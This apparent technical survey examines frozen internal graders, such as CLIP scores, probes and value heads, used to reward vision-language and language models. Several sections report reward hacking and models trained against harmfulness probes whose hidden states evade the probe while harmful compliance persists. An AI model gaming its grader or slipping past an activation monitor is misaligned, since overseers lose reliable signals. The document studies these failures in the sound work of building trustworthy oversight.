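# When a Frozen Component of a Model Grades the Rest of the Same Model

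## What it means for one part of a model to grade the rest

Developers train language models partly by scoring what the models produce and adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores usually come from outside the model: from people, another model, a program that checks answers, or the environment in which the model acts. In some methods, they come from an internal grader, which is a component of the model, or a small classifier attached to it, that scores what the rest produces. Developers often keep the internal grader frozen, which means that its weights do not change while the rest of the model trains.

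A vision-language model accepts an image and a prompt and answers in text. Asked to describe a photograph of a kitchen with a kettle, a wooden table and a window, it might mention all three and add a cat asleep on the table, though the photograph shows no cat. This error is usually called object hallucination, which *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?* (2025) defines as text that includes objects that do not correspond to the image. It remains common, at least in small open models. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had the model Qwen3-VL-8B describe 500 photographs, and the standard automatic count found at least one absent object in 57.8% of the descriptions. That count has known faults (it treats the colour word "orange" as the fruit, and it includes the dog in "no dog"), and correcting them lowers the figure to 46.0%.

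Most vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, an adapter converts those vectors into a form the language model can read, and the language model writes the text. In the LLaVA family, the vision encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to place a picture and its matching caption close together. CLIP can therefore score how well a phrase matches an image with very little computation. The image encoder turns the kitchen photograph into one vector, the text encoder turns "a photo of a cat" into another, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cat scores 0.16 and the kettle scores 0.27, then according to the model's own vision encoder, the cat is a poor match for the photograph that the language model has just described.

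Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, ran this check on yes-or-no object questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly, and the encoder gave the right answer 83% of the time. If "present" is the positive class, as is normal for this benchmark, the reported precision and recall imply that about four in five of these errors concerned objects that were in the picture but that LLaVA had missed. When the object was absent, the encoder marked it absent only about 15% of the time. Changing the cutoff on the cosine would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. The low match for the cat in the kitchen example therefore shows how such a grader works when it succeeds, and makes the encoder look more reliable on absent objects than it was in this test.

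### What a score is for

The policy is the part of the model whose outputs receive the score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives a probability to each possible action in a given state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the kitchen case, the policy is the language model together with its adapter, and the vision encoder is the grader. A score that training tries to raise is called a reward.

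The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N, which changes no weights. The developer samples N outputs from the policy and keeps the one the grader scores highest. If three of eight kitchen descriptions leave out the cat, the encoder's score should favour one of those three. N can be large. In one comparison in *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) drew 50 candidate continuations per prompt. Every answer requires N generations, and the method can only pick from what the policy already produces.

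Scores can also become training data. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better than the other. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, build such pairs in a way that comes close to the kitchen example. They sample many candidate sentences, score each by combining its CLIP match with the probability that the language model itself gave it, and add up the sentence scores for each full response. The responses with the highest and lowest totals form the pair. They then train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

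−log σ( α log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − α log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here x is the prompt, y_w and y_l are the better and worse responses, π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference copy of it, α is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the better response more than that of the worse one, both measured relative to the reference copy. The formula uses only the order of the two responses, so a cat-free description that the grader slightly prefers counts as much as one it strongly prefers. If the grader gets the order backwards, training pushes the policy towards descriptions that mention the cat.

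Reinforcement learning uses the size of the score as well. The policy produces an output, the grader scores it, and the training algorithm makes outputs with above-average scores more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy a long way from where it started, so developers usually subtract a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward as

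R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where r is the grader's score, π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made some description ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the description loses 0.23 of its reward. It has to earn that back in score. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the grader learned to give sensible scores. The second reason matters a good deal for internal graders, since nobody trained a vision encoder to score text that a policy has bent towards pleasing it.

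### Four kinds of internal grader

The vision encoder in the kitchen example cannot compute the score alone, because the score also needs CLIP's text encoder, which a model like LLaVA does not contain. Zhou and colleagues used a CLIP model whose image encoder corresponds to the one in the model they were training, so only the text encoder came from outside that model.

Some models both read and generate images. The part that reads images and produces text, called the understanding branch, can grade the images that the rest of the model generates. In *SRUM*, Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that such a model can often tell that an image does not match a prompt even when it cannot generate one that does. They have the understanding branch score each generated image as a whole and region by region. They then store the scores and train only the generating part on them.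 *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) bases its reward on the same gap between understanding and generation.

A value head is an output layer that predicts the expected reward for a partial output. Given "On the table there is a", it estimates how well the finished description will score if the policy continues from there. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains such a value function alongside the policy to judge whether the policy did better or worse than expected. Most developers discard it after training, as Liu and colleagues point out, although it is one of the few graders trained to score unfinished text.

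A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as "this claim is false", from a model's hidden states, the vectors that a network computes between input and output. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of the language model Gemma-3-12B. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels by searching the web to check claims. The probes learned to predict these labels, and their outputs then served as the reward. A probe differs from a vision encoder that receives only the policy's finished text, because it reads hidden states, which in some designs are the policy's own.

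### Which graders count as internal

Papers use "self-rewarding", "intrinsic" and "internal feedback" for quite different arrangements, so this report defines an internal grader by two conditions. Its weights come from the same model as the policy, and it is either a part distinguishable from the policy or a small readout attached to the model. "The same model" means the model as it stood when the policy's training began, so a probe attached to a frozen copy of the starting weights also counts as internal. This includes the reward probes of Prasad and colleagues, which run on such a copy.

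Where the grader's labels come from doesn't matter for the test. Those probes learned from an outside judge and still pass, because after training, the score requires only the model and the readout. But the readout has to be small, because a large one could learn the whole task itself and would amount to a second model. A small readout can express few solutions and has to build on features the model already has, as Prasad and colleagues argue of theirs.

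Some value functions fail by this standard. Stiennon and colleagues gave theirs a full network that shares no parameters with the policy, because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. Liu and colleagues also treat the value model as a separate network. A value head on the policy's own layers passes. Only the image half of the CLIP score passes, but it is reasonable to call the score internal with that reservation, since the evidence about the photograph comes through the encoder that the policy depends on.

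*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) prompts a whole language model to grade its own answers. The model writes four responses to a prompt and scores each out of five, and the best and worst become a preference pair. The same network writes and grades, so each round of training changes both abilities. Yuan and colleagues want this because they hope the judge will improve along with the writer. But the method fails the test, because nobody can hold the grader fixed while training the policy without keeping a second copy of the entire model. *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has a model describe an image and then answer the question again from its description alone. The reward depends on whether that answer matches the known correct one. This method also uses the whole model, and the answer key is external feedback.

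Wang and Lai's results suggest that the distinction between a whole model and a part of it matters, because a readout of a model's hidden states can catch errors that the same model confirms when asked. They asked models separately about each object in their own image descriptions ("Is there a cat in this image?"). The models answered no for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented and yes for the rest. Wang and Lai also trained a linear scorer, in effect a probe, on hidden states, without human labels. The scorer ranked 68% to 82% of the invented objects that the models had affirmed among the riskiest 35% of all mentions, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the models had affirmed.

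Understanding branches are borderline cases. Bagel, the main model in Jin and colleagues' experiments, has specialised sub-networks for different kinds of data that exchange information through a shared attention mechanism, so one can freeze the reading part and train the drawing part. A model that used one undivided network for both jobs would fail for the same reason as the self-judging language model.

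A reward model that starts as a copy of the policy is a harder case. Stiennon and colleagues took their supervised summarisation model, added a randomly initialised linear layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result to predict which of two summaries people prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) likewise begins with a random linear function of the policy's final embedding. Before training, such a reward model is a small readout on the policy's own weights. Training on human comparisons then changes the body of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model too, producing a second network the same size as the policy, so it fails the test for being part of the same model. If they had trained only the linear layer, the result would have been a probe and would have passed. The two networks may still share errors because they started from the same weights, so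 failing the test doesn't show that the reward model is independent of the policy.

Rewards computed from the policy's own confidence fail in a simpler way. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) reward a model for answers in which its next-token probabilities are sharply peaked. The grader is a formula applied to the policy's output probabilities, with no separate component whose assessment could differ from the policy's. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that such rewards amplify the model's existing preferences.

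### Why use one, and what can go wrong

An internal grader can be much cheaper than an external one. Prasad and colleagues estimate that their probes are about 90 times cheaper per scored correction than the outside judge that supplied the labels. An internal grader can also score every sentence, token or image region, whereas an answer checker gives one verdict at the end. And it can draw on information that the model represents but does not use. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) probed two vision-language models that had given wrong answers about the colour, material or shape of objects. They estimated that the hidden states contained evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's. In the remaining errors, the evidence was missing from the hidden states, so a grader that relies on those states cannot use it either.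 This is one way to get a shared blind spot, where the grader misses an error for the same reason the policy makes it. The other worry is reward hacking, in which training raises the grader's score without improving what the score was meant to measure. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) reports that captioning models trained only on a CLIP-based reward scored well on it but produced repetitive, ungrammatical captions.

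## What freezing the grader keeps fixed and what can still change

Freezing a grader fixes its weights, but its scores also depend on its input. If that input includes hidden states from a network that is still training, those states can change, and the same sentence can get a different score at the end of training than at the start. This cannot happen if the grader's only input is the finished output.

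### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the score depends on nothing except the prompt and the output:

s = g(x, y).

Here x is the prompt, including any image, and y is the policy's output. The CLIP score of a kitchen description has this form. The developer supplies the photograph and g stays the same, so the policy can raise its score only by writing different text. This no longer holds if the developer fine-tunes the vision encoder along with the language model, because g then changes too.

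A probe needs hidden states, so the developer has to choose which network computes them. One option is to store a copy of the model from before training and run it over the text that the policy wrote:

s = w·h_base(x, y) + b.

The vector h_base(x, y) is the frozen copy's hidden state for prompt x and output y, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot product multiplies w and h_base(x, y) entry by entry and adds up the results. The copy doesn't write an answer of its own. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a probe flags reasoning steps that a model writes for show. The current policy generates the text, and a separate frozen copy of the base model then processes exactly that text.

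Because w, b and the copy never change, this score again depends only on x and y. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses such a probe to reward a model for writing training tasks of the right difficulty, and points out that the policy cannot gain by shifting the activations that the probe reads. A probe on a stored copy is therefore an output-reading grader, meaning one that the policy can influence only through the text, image or action it produces, even though the probe reads hidden states. This method requires running every output through a second model as well.

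The cheaper option is to use the hidden states that the policy computes anyway:

s = w·h_θ(x, y) + b,

where θ stands for the policy's current weights. This is an activation-reading grader, one that takes the policy's own current hidden states as input. The probe is as frozen as before. But training can now raise the score either by changing y or by changing θ so that the same y produces different hidden states.

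The two probe formulas agree before training starts, because θ still equals the stored weights. Best-of-N on an untrained model therefore gives the same result with either formula.

### The same text with a different score

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, and a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = 0 classifies a sentence about the kitchen photograph as true if its score is positive. At the start, the sentence about the kettle has the hidden state (2, 0) and scores 2, while the sentence about the cat has the hidden state (0, 2) and scores −2.

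Suppose training moves every hidden state by (2, −2). The kettle sentence moves to (4, −2) and scores 6. The cat sentence is still false, but it moves to (2, 0) and scores 2, as the true sentence did before the shift. A probe on a stored copy would still receive (0, 2) for the cat sentence and score it −2.

This shift makes the cutoff wrong but does not change the ranking. The two sentences still score 4 points apart, and setting b to −4 would fix the probe. A rotation does more damage. If training instead rotates the original hidden states by a quarter turn, the kettle sentence moves to (0, 2) and the cat sentence to (−2, 0). The old probe scores both at −2, so it cannot distinguish them, although a new probe with w = (1, 1) would score them 2 and −2.

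Real models show both kinds of movement. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) fine-tuned two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to lower a harmfulness probe's score on their own hidden states. With a frozen probe, the average scores of harmful and harmless completions fell together. The harmful average crossed the cutoff into the "harmless" region, but the two groups stayed separable, much as in the shift above. When the probe was repeatedly refit to the changing model, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees.

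### Using the score as a reward or as a loss

How strongly training pushes on the hidden states depends on whether the score is used as a reward or a loss. A reward is a number attached to an output, so no gradient passes through the grader. If the score is a loss, the gradient flows back through the probe into the policy's hidden states, and then into the weights that computed them.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the gradient into two terms that make the difference exact. Simplified to a single score per output, which training is meant to raise, the split is

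∇E[s] = E[ s_θ(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] + E[ ∇s_θ(x, y) ].

The first term changes which outputs the policy tends to produce, and the second changes the score of an output that already exists. Training on the score as a reward keeps only the first term. With an output-reading grader, the second term is zero anyway, because the score doesn't depend on θ once x and y are given. With a probe on the policy's own hidden states, the second term isn't zero. The gradient of w·h + b with respect to h is w, so each step pushes the hidden states along the probe's weight vector. The move by (2, −2) in the example was such a push, since it equals 2w.

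Libon and colleagues used a loss of this sort. For each token it equals max(0, 1 + z), where z is the probe's harmfulness score, so it reaches zero once every token scores −1 or lower. The loss is the same whether the score fell because the text became harmless or only because the hidden states moved across the cutoff. A KL term keeps the model's behaviour close to the original on ordinary instructions, but it doesn't directly limit the hidden states that harmful requests produce.

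Fel and colleagues compared the two uses with the same harmfulness probe. They measured how well the original probe still separated harmful from safe answers in the trained model, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores above a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing). After 50 updates with the gradient running through the probe, AUROC had fallen from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. With the probe as a reward, it stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In a longer run of 400 updates on Mistral-7B, the gradient version lowered it to 0.30, so the probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. A newly fitted linear probe still reached at least 0.83. These were single runs, but the gap is large.

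A further test in the same work shows that whether a loss harms the probe depends on the path its gradient takes. Fel and colleagues started with a loss computed on a frozen copy, so the gradient reached the policy only through its token probabilities. When they added a loss on the policy's own hidden states, the original probe's AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.67 on Mistral, and by 0.10 to 0.74 on a Llama model.

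However, the hidden states can still change when the gradient is blocked. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles in an environment that also contained a forbidden file with the answer, and penalised attempts to open it. When the gradient ran through the score, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions) fell from 0.98 to 0.57. In the versions without that gradient, it ended between 0.87 and 0.90. One of these versions took its penalty from a different, frozen model and never used the policy's hidden states during training. The probe lost accuracy there too, so ordinary training causes some of the change.

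### Adapters on a frozen backbone

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains an adapter made of two thin matrices, B and A, with far fewer entries than W. The layer then multiplies its input by W + BA instead of W. The backbone is accurately called frozen, but the hidden states depend on the sum, so they change when the adapter does. Libon and colleagues trained only adapters, and the hidden states still changed in a way that evaded their frozen probe.

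Adapters can degrade a probe even when they aren't trained against it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two models, froze the probes, and retested them after routine updates that did not involve them. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning, but in only about 2% after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision. Across all the updates, there was a large drop in 57% of tests of probes for personal information, compared with 8% for probes related to refusal. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a loss of 8.1 AUROC points on a 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning on only 256 examples of refusals.

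Probes can decay further with longer training. Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes on a model still in training decayed to near chance within 1,500 steps. In both Duan's and Dingeto's experiments, the information had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan and Dingeto each ran the old and new versions of the model on the same texts and, without needing labels, fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. The map restored the probe in all nine of Dingeto's cases and in all 111 of Duan's that needed repair.

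Large drift isn't inevitable, though. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used reinforcement learning with a reward that taught a model to bluff on logic problems, and a linear probe from before that training could still read the true answer. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on the original model during training. When they switched to the trained policy's hidden states afterwards, they saw almost no change in how many false claims the model fixed or withdrew, but they checked this in only a single run. Knowing that a probe is frozen isn't enough to predict how much drift will occur, so a developer who relies on the policy's own hidden states has to test the probe again after training.

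The developer can keep the probe's input fixed for any given text in two ways. The first is to switch the adapter off, which recovers the original model exactly as long as nobody has merged the adapter into the backbone. The developer can then compute h_base without storing a second full set of weights, though this still takes a second pass. The second is to train only layers above the one the probe reads, since a hidden state depends only on the layers below it. Libon and colleagues' harmfulness probe read layer 19, but their adapters were in every layer, so training could still change the probe's input.

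### Shared backbones and refitted probes

If two branches of a model share weights, training one changes the other. In *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models*, Zhou, Gan and Wang (2026) train the image-generating and image-reading branches of Janus-Pro-1B, which share one backbone, and update all of the model's parameters. If the image-reading branch graded the pictures, it would be a grader g_θ whose weights changed with every update. Zhou, Gan and Wang instead use a separate frozen reward model for scoring, so the feedback is external. To keep the grader internal and frozen, a developer would have to store a copy of the model from before training, and that copy would again be an output-reading grader.

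A probe that developers refit during training is no longer frozen, since w and b change, but its training labels still keep the standard fixed. After each update of the model, Libon and colleagues ran the current version over the same labelled completions they had used at the start, and continued fitting the probe on the new hidden states. Refitting can matter a good deal for behaviour. In their harmfulness runs, the frozen probe's loss went to zero while much of the harmful compliance remained, and refitting the probe reduced that compliance.

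A linear probe can miss what a model has learned even when the probe is refitted often. Fel and colleagues studied refitting in a small artificial network by deleting the direction that carried an unwanted feature and periodically finding that direction again. When they refitted every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could detect. When they refitted every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a small neural network could still recover the feature almost perfectly and the model still used it. This result comes from one run of a toy model, and deleting a direction is a stronger intervention than penalising a score.

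### What freezing costs

A frozen grader applies what it learned from one set of outputs to everything the policy later produces. It cannot adjust as training moves the policy away from those outputs.

Wolf and colleagues ran into this with their task-writing model. They had trained its probe on a fixed set of tasks, labelled by whether a solver model succeeded on some attempts and failed on most. When that probe was the only grader, the task-writing model drifted towards a single topic. Using several probes and taking the lowest of their scores reduced the problem, and the model still produced 86% more tasks of the intended difficulty than before training. In Fel and colleagues' harmlessness runs, a reward from a frozen copy eventually led to long moralising passages and repeated refusals. The grader had learned only to distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, so it gave these responses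 low harmfulness scores and could not penalise them for being useless.

Letting the grader keep learning can be worse than freezing it if it learns from the wrong signal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests a separate reward model that is frozen after an initial phase, while the policy continues to train on its predictions. Freezing was enough where the reward model had already captured the true goal. Where it hadn't, as in the Absent Supervisor environment, the policy hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. But the paper explains that without a filter on the training data, an unfrozen reward model would have fitted the bonus that the environment gave for hacking.

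A grader that adapts therefore needs new labels that the policy's exploit has not already corrupted. Wolf and colleagues also tried updating their probe this way. When the probe rated a task highly but the solver's attempts showed that the task had the wrong difficulty, they used it as a negative example for the next probe. This requires running the solver again, which the probe was meant to avoid.

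## Which errors the grader can see and which it shares

Freezing a grader keeps its standard fixed, but this helps only if the grader catches the errors that the policy makes. A part of the same model might miss them, because it works from the same image features or learned from the same data. The argument that it can catch them anyway has four steps:

1. When the policy makes an error, the model often encodes the evidence for the right answer.
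2. The policy's output fails to use that evidence.
3. A readout, such as a probe or a CLIP score, can recover it.
4. The readout can therefore flag the error.

Suppose the kettle in the kitchen photograph is red and the model calls it blue. The argument works if the model's vectors for that part of the image indicate red, the language model doesn't use that information when it writes the sentence, and a probe on those vectors gives "blue" a low score. It fails if the vectors don't distinguish red from blue, or if the probe can detect the red only when it is given the kettle's location.

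### Evidence that a model encodes but does not use

Veikherman and colleagues estimated that evidence went unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, using questions about single objects in about 6,000 photographs. For every image patch that covered the object, they passed the language model's vector through the model's own output layer, which ranks the vocabulary. If "red" ranks above the other colours at the patches covering a kettle, that counts as evidence for red. A logistic regression combines these scores across layers, and a second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The evidence for the colour cannot come from the question, because the image comes first in the input and each vector depends only on what precedes it.

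The probe can be wrong in both directions, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. They added noise to the object in each image that the model had got wrong and counted how often the probe then found no evidence. The bound is

share of errors with encoded evidence ≥ 1 − P(no evidence found | original image) / P(no evidence found | noisy image).

For LLaVA, the probe found no evidence in 15.6% of the errors on the original images. The lower bound of 77.5% implies that noise raised this to about 69%, since 1 − 15.6/69.3 is 0.775. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds assume that the probe reports "no evidence" at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when noise has weakened it, and nobody can check this directly. If the probe relies partly on what such objects usually look like, and the noise hides what the object is as well as its colour, the assumption could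 fail and the true share could be lower than the bound.

In a further test, they increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of those where it had not. The difference supports the diagnosis, though most errors remained in both groups. The corrections in the second group may mean that the probe missed some evidence, or that some answers became right by chance.

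Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, located the loss more precisely by training linear probes to recognise dog breeds and bird species from the output of the vision encoder, the adapter and the language model. For LLaVA-1.5, the probe on the vision encoder was right 92.1% of the time and the probe on the adapter 88.0%, but the model's written answers were right only 27.3%. This comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples of each breed, while dog breeds made up only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data. But a probe trained the same way on the language model's output reached only 30.0%, so the extra labels cannot account for the whole gap.

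The gap between the encoder probe and the written answers varies widely between tasks. When LLaVA-1.5 had to count up to four objects, the probe scored 93.0% and the written answers 81.0%. With common objects, the figures were 98.0% and 93.6%. A larger language model narrows the gap. On dog breeds, LLaVA-NeXT's written answers improved from 31.0% with 7 billion parameters to 49.4% with 34 billion, while the encoder probe stayed at about 90%. For spatial relations such as "above" and "left of", the full model did better than the probes on its encoder. An encoder-based grader could therefore help with the kettle's type and still mark down a correct sentence about its position.

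A language model can outperform a readout of its own encoder because it combines information from different parts of the image. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (Takishita, Gala and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaVA-family models by measuring how highly the name of a body part, such as a cat's ear, ranked at the patches showing it. Blocking attention inside the CLIP encoder between those patches and the rest of the image removed the context that makes an ear recognisable, but the language model's attention largely restored the ranking. Blocking attention in both components made the ranking collapse. Blocking it only in the language model had little effect, so the language model normally relies on the encoder's representations and compensates when they are poor.

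The other patches in this experiment still contained the rest of the cat, so the language model did not create visual evidence. But the result shows that a readout of a few patches can miss evidence that the policy later assembles. A CLIP score can also miss evidence, because it compresses the image into one vector, whereas LLaVA reads a vector for each patch. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025), LLaVA's accuracy on charts that a CLIP model had matched incorrectly rose steadily as fine-tuning continued, so a failed CLIP match is weak evidence that the encoder lacks the information.

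### Facts that language models encode but do not state

Language models show a similar gap for factual knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking for example who wrote a book or which company makes a vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had never produced it. They then measured knowledge by how well a score S ranks the answers:

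K = (pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (all pairs).

Here q is the question, and each pair contains a correct answer a and an incorrect answer ã. A linear probe on the hidden states gave a higher K than any of the scores computed from the model's output probabilities, in all three models and for all four types of fact. The relative difference averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

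One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. When prompted to check individual answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same 0.98 probability of being correct. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and every BMW answer less than 0.07.

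Better ranking improved accuracy only slightly. Taking the model's most likely token at each step gave 21.2% correct answers on average. Using the probe to choose the best of 1,000 sampled answers gave 23.7%, while a perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so the probe captured about a tenth of the available improvement. A probe can rank most pairs correctly and still choose a wrong answer, because only one wrong answer has to score above the right one. Gekhman and colleagues also suggest that the model may sometimes reach the right answer by guessing, in which case the hidden states contain nothing to recognise it by.

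Sampling also limits how much selecting with the probe can help. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, but the model had not produced it once. Selecting with the probe would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, a gain that best-of-N alone cannot deliver.

### From recoverable evidence to a flagged error

Recovering evidence in an experiment is easier than grading. Veikherman and colleagues gave their probe the correct attribute and the object's outline, then tested whether it found evidence for that attribute. A grader would have to find the kettle without help and reject "blue" without knowing that "red" is correct. The 84.4% is therefore an estimate of how often the evidence exists, and a working grader could catch a much smaller share of errors.

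*Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much giving a readout the locations of the shapes can matter. In its task, the model must match a marked shape or point in one image to one of four options in another. With random squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% correctly, while readouts given the locations reached 100%. But the matching squiggles were exact copies, so a readout with the locations can solve the task by comparing pixels. A probe limited to the position from which the model gives its answer reached 64%, which is a fairer measure of what the model had computed but did not use.

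On photographs, this fairer gap nearly vanished. For matching points in two views of the same scene, the probe scored 80.4% and the model's answers scored 77.8% after Zhang corrected them for a preference for particular answer letters. For matching parts of two different objects of the same kind, the probe scored 43.3% and the corrected answers 46.0%. A readout that received the locations scored 16 points higher than the probe on this second task, so the evidence was in the model. However, a grader without the locations would have no advantage over the policy.

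Zhang also removed or amplified the signal that the probe read in the squiggle task, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so the model was evidently not using this signal to answer. This is an advantage for best-of-N, because the signal can differ from the model's answer. It is a weakness if training sends gradients through the hidden states, because the signal could shift without any change in the answer.

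The layer that the probe reads also matters. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of images, one ordinary and one edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with three legs. In one set of 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary images and only 6 of the edited ones. When the model gave the familiar count for an edited image, a probe at some intermediate layer still assigned the true count more than half the probability in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. Probes on late layers increasingly favoured the familiar count, so a grader that reads those layers would tend to repeat the policy's mistake. These percentages somewhat overstate how often a grader could detect the error, because they count a case if any sufficiently accurate layer shows the true count, whereas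 a developer has to choose the layers in advance.

Wang and Lai's scorer is still the best evidence that a readout can flag errors in a model's own text without image annotations. It ranked most of the invented objects that the model had affirmed among the riskiest mentions. Overall, the evidence for internal grading is much stronger for object recognition and simple attributes than for spatial relations or matching parts across photographs.

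### Shared blind spots

Errors whose evidence the model never encoded are the clearest candidates for a shared blind spot. For a given kind of error, the relevant quantity is

m = P(grader misses the error | policy makes the error).

In a shared blind spot, m is high. Because m covers only cases where the policy errs, a grader's overall accuracy is a poor guide to it. If the policy is right 90% of the time, a grader that approves everything is 90% accurate but misses every error.

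Suppose the policy makes 100 errors. The model encodes the evidence for the right answer in 70 of them and lacks it in the other 30, which is roughly the split Veikherman and colleagues estimate for Qwen. An internal grader catches 80% of the first group and none of the second. An outside grader catches 60% of all errors, and its misses are independent of the internal grader's. The 80% and 60% are invented for illustration.

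| | Evidence encoded | Evidence missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's errors | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Internal grader catches | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Errors left over | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Outside grader catches of these | 8.4 | 18 | 26.4 |
| The two together catch | 64.4 | 18 | 82.4 |

A second internal grader on the same encoder could catch some or all of the 14 encoded errors that the first one missed, but the total could never exceed 70. Adding the outside grader instead raises the total to about 82. Alone, the outside grader catches only four more errors than the first internal grader, but most of the errors it adds are among the 30 that no readout of the encoder can detect.

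The ceiling of 70 applies to graders that catch errors by recovering the right answer. A probe might also respond to signs of uncertainty and give low scores to claims with little evidence in the hidden states. This could catch some of the 30, but it would also penalise the model's correct guesses.

The figure of 82 assumes that the two graders catch errors independently. Suppose the outside grader still catches 60 errors, but 54 are in the encoded group and 6 in the other. Together, the two graders then catch about 73. If the 60 instead include all 56 that the internal grader catches, the total is 60.

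Training increases the share of remaining errors that fall in the grader's blind spot. If it eliminated every error that the internal grader catches, 44 errors would be left, and the share with missing evidence would rise from 30% to 68%. The grader would then flag nothing, which a developer with no other source of feedback could mistake for success.

### Evidence that related components fail together

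*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for shared failures in models built on CLIP. It collected pairs of images that CLIP represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, a vision encoder trained without text, represents quite differently (below 0.6). It then used these pairs to pose 300 simple questions about visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of them correctly. Models scored only if they answered correctly for both images in a pair, so random guessing would give 25%. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models did worse than that. A model whose encoder barely distinguishes the two images would be expected to give the same answer for both, which is right for only one of them and so scores nothing.

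CLIP also did badly as a grader. The CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 correctly matched two captions to two images for 20.0% of pairs, and for none of the pairs that differed in orientation. Larger CLIP-style models improved on only two of the nine kinds of visual difference. Across the nine kinds, the scores of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 had a correlation above 0.7. A CLIP score would therefore have been least useful for the details that LLaVA was most likely to get wrong.

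Nine categories are few for a correlation, and a low score on both sides doesn't prove that the encoder lacks the information. Chandhok and colleagues agree that the encoder is to blame on spatial tasks but dispute that it is generally to blame. Still, the weakness has been hard to remove. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP models to represent images more like DINOv2 does, and accuracy on the caption-matching test rose by only 2 to 3 points.

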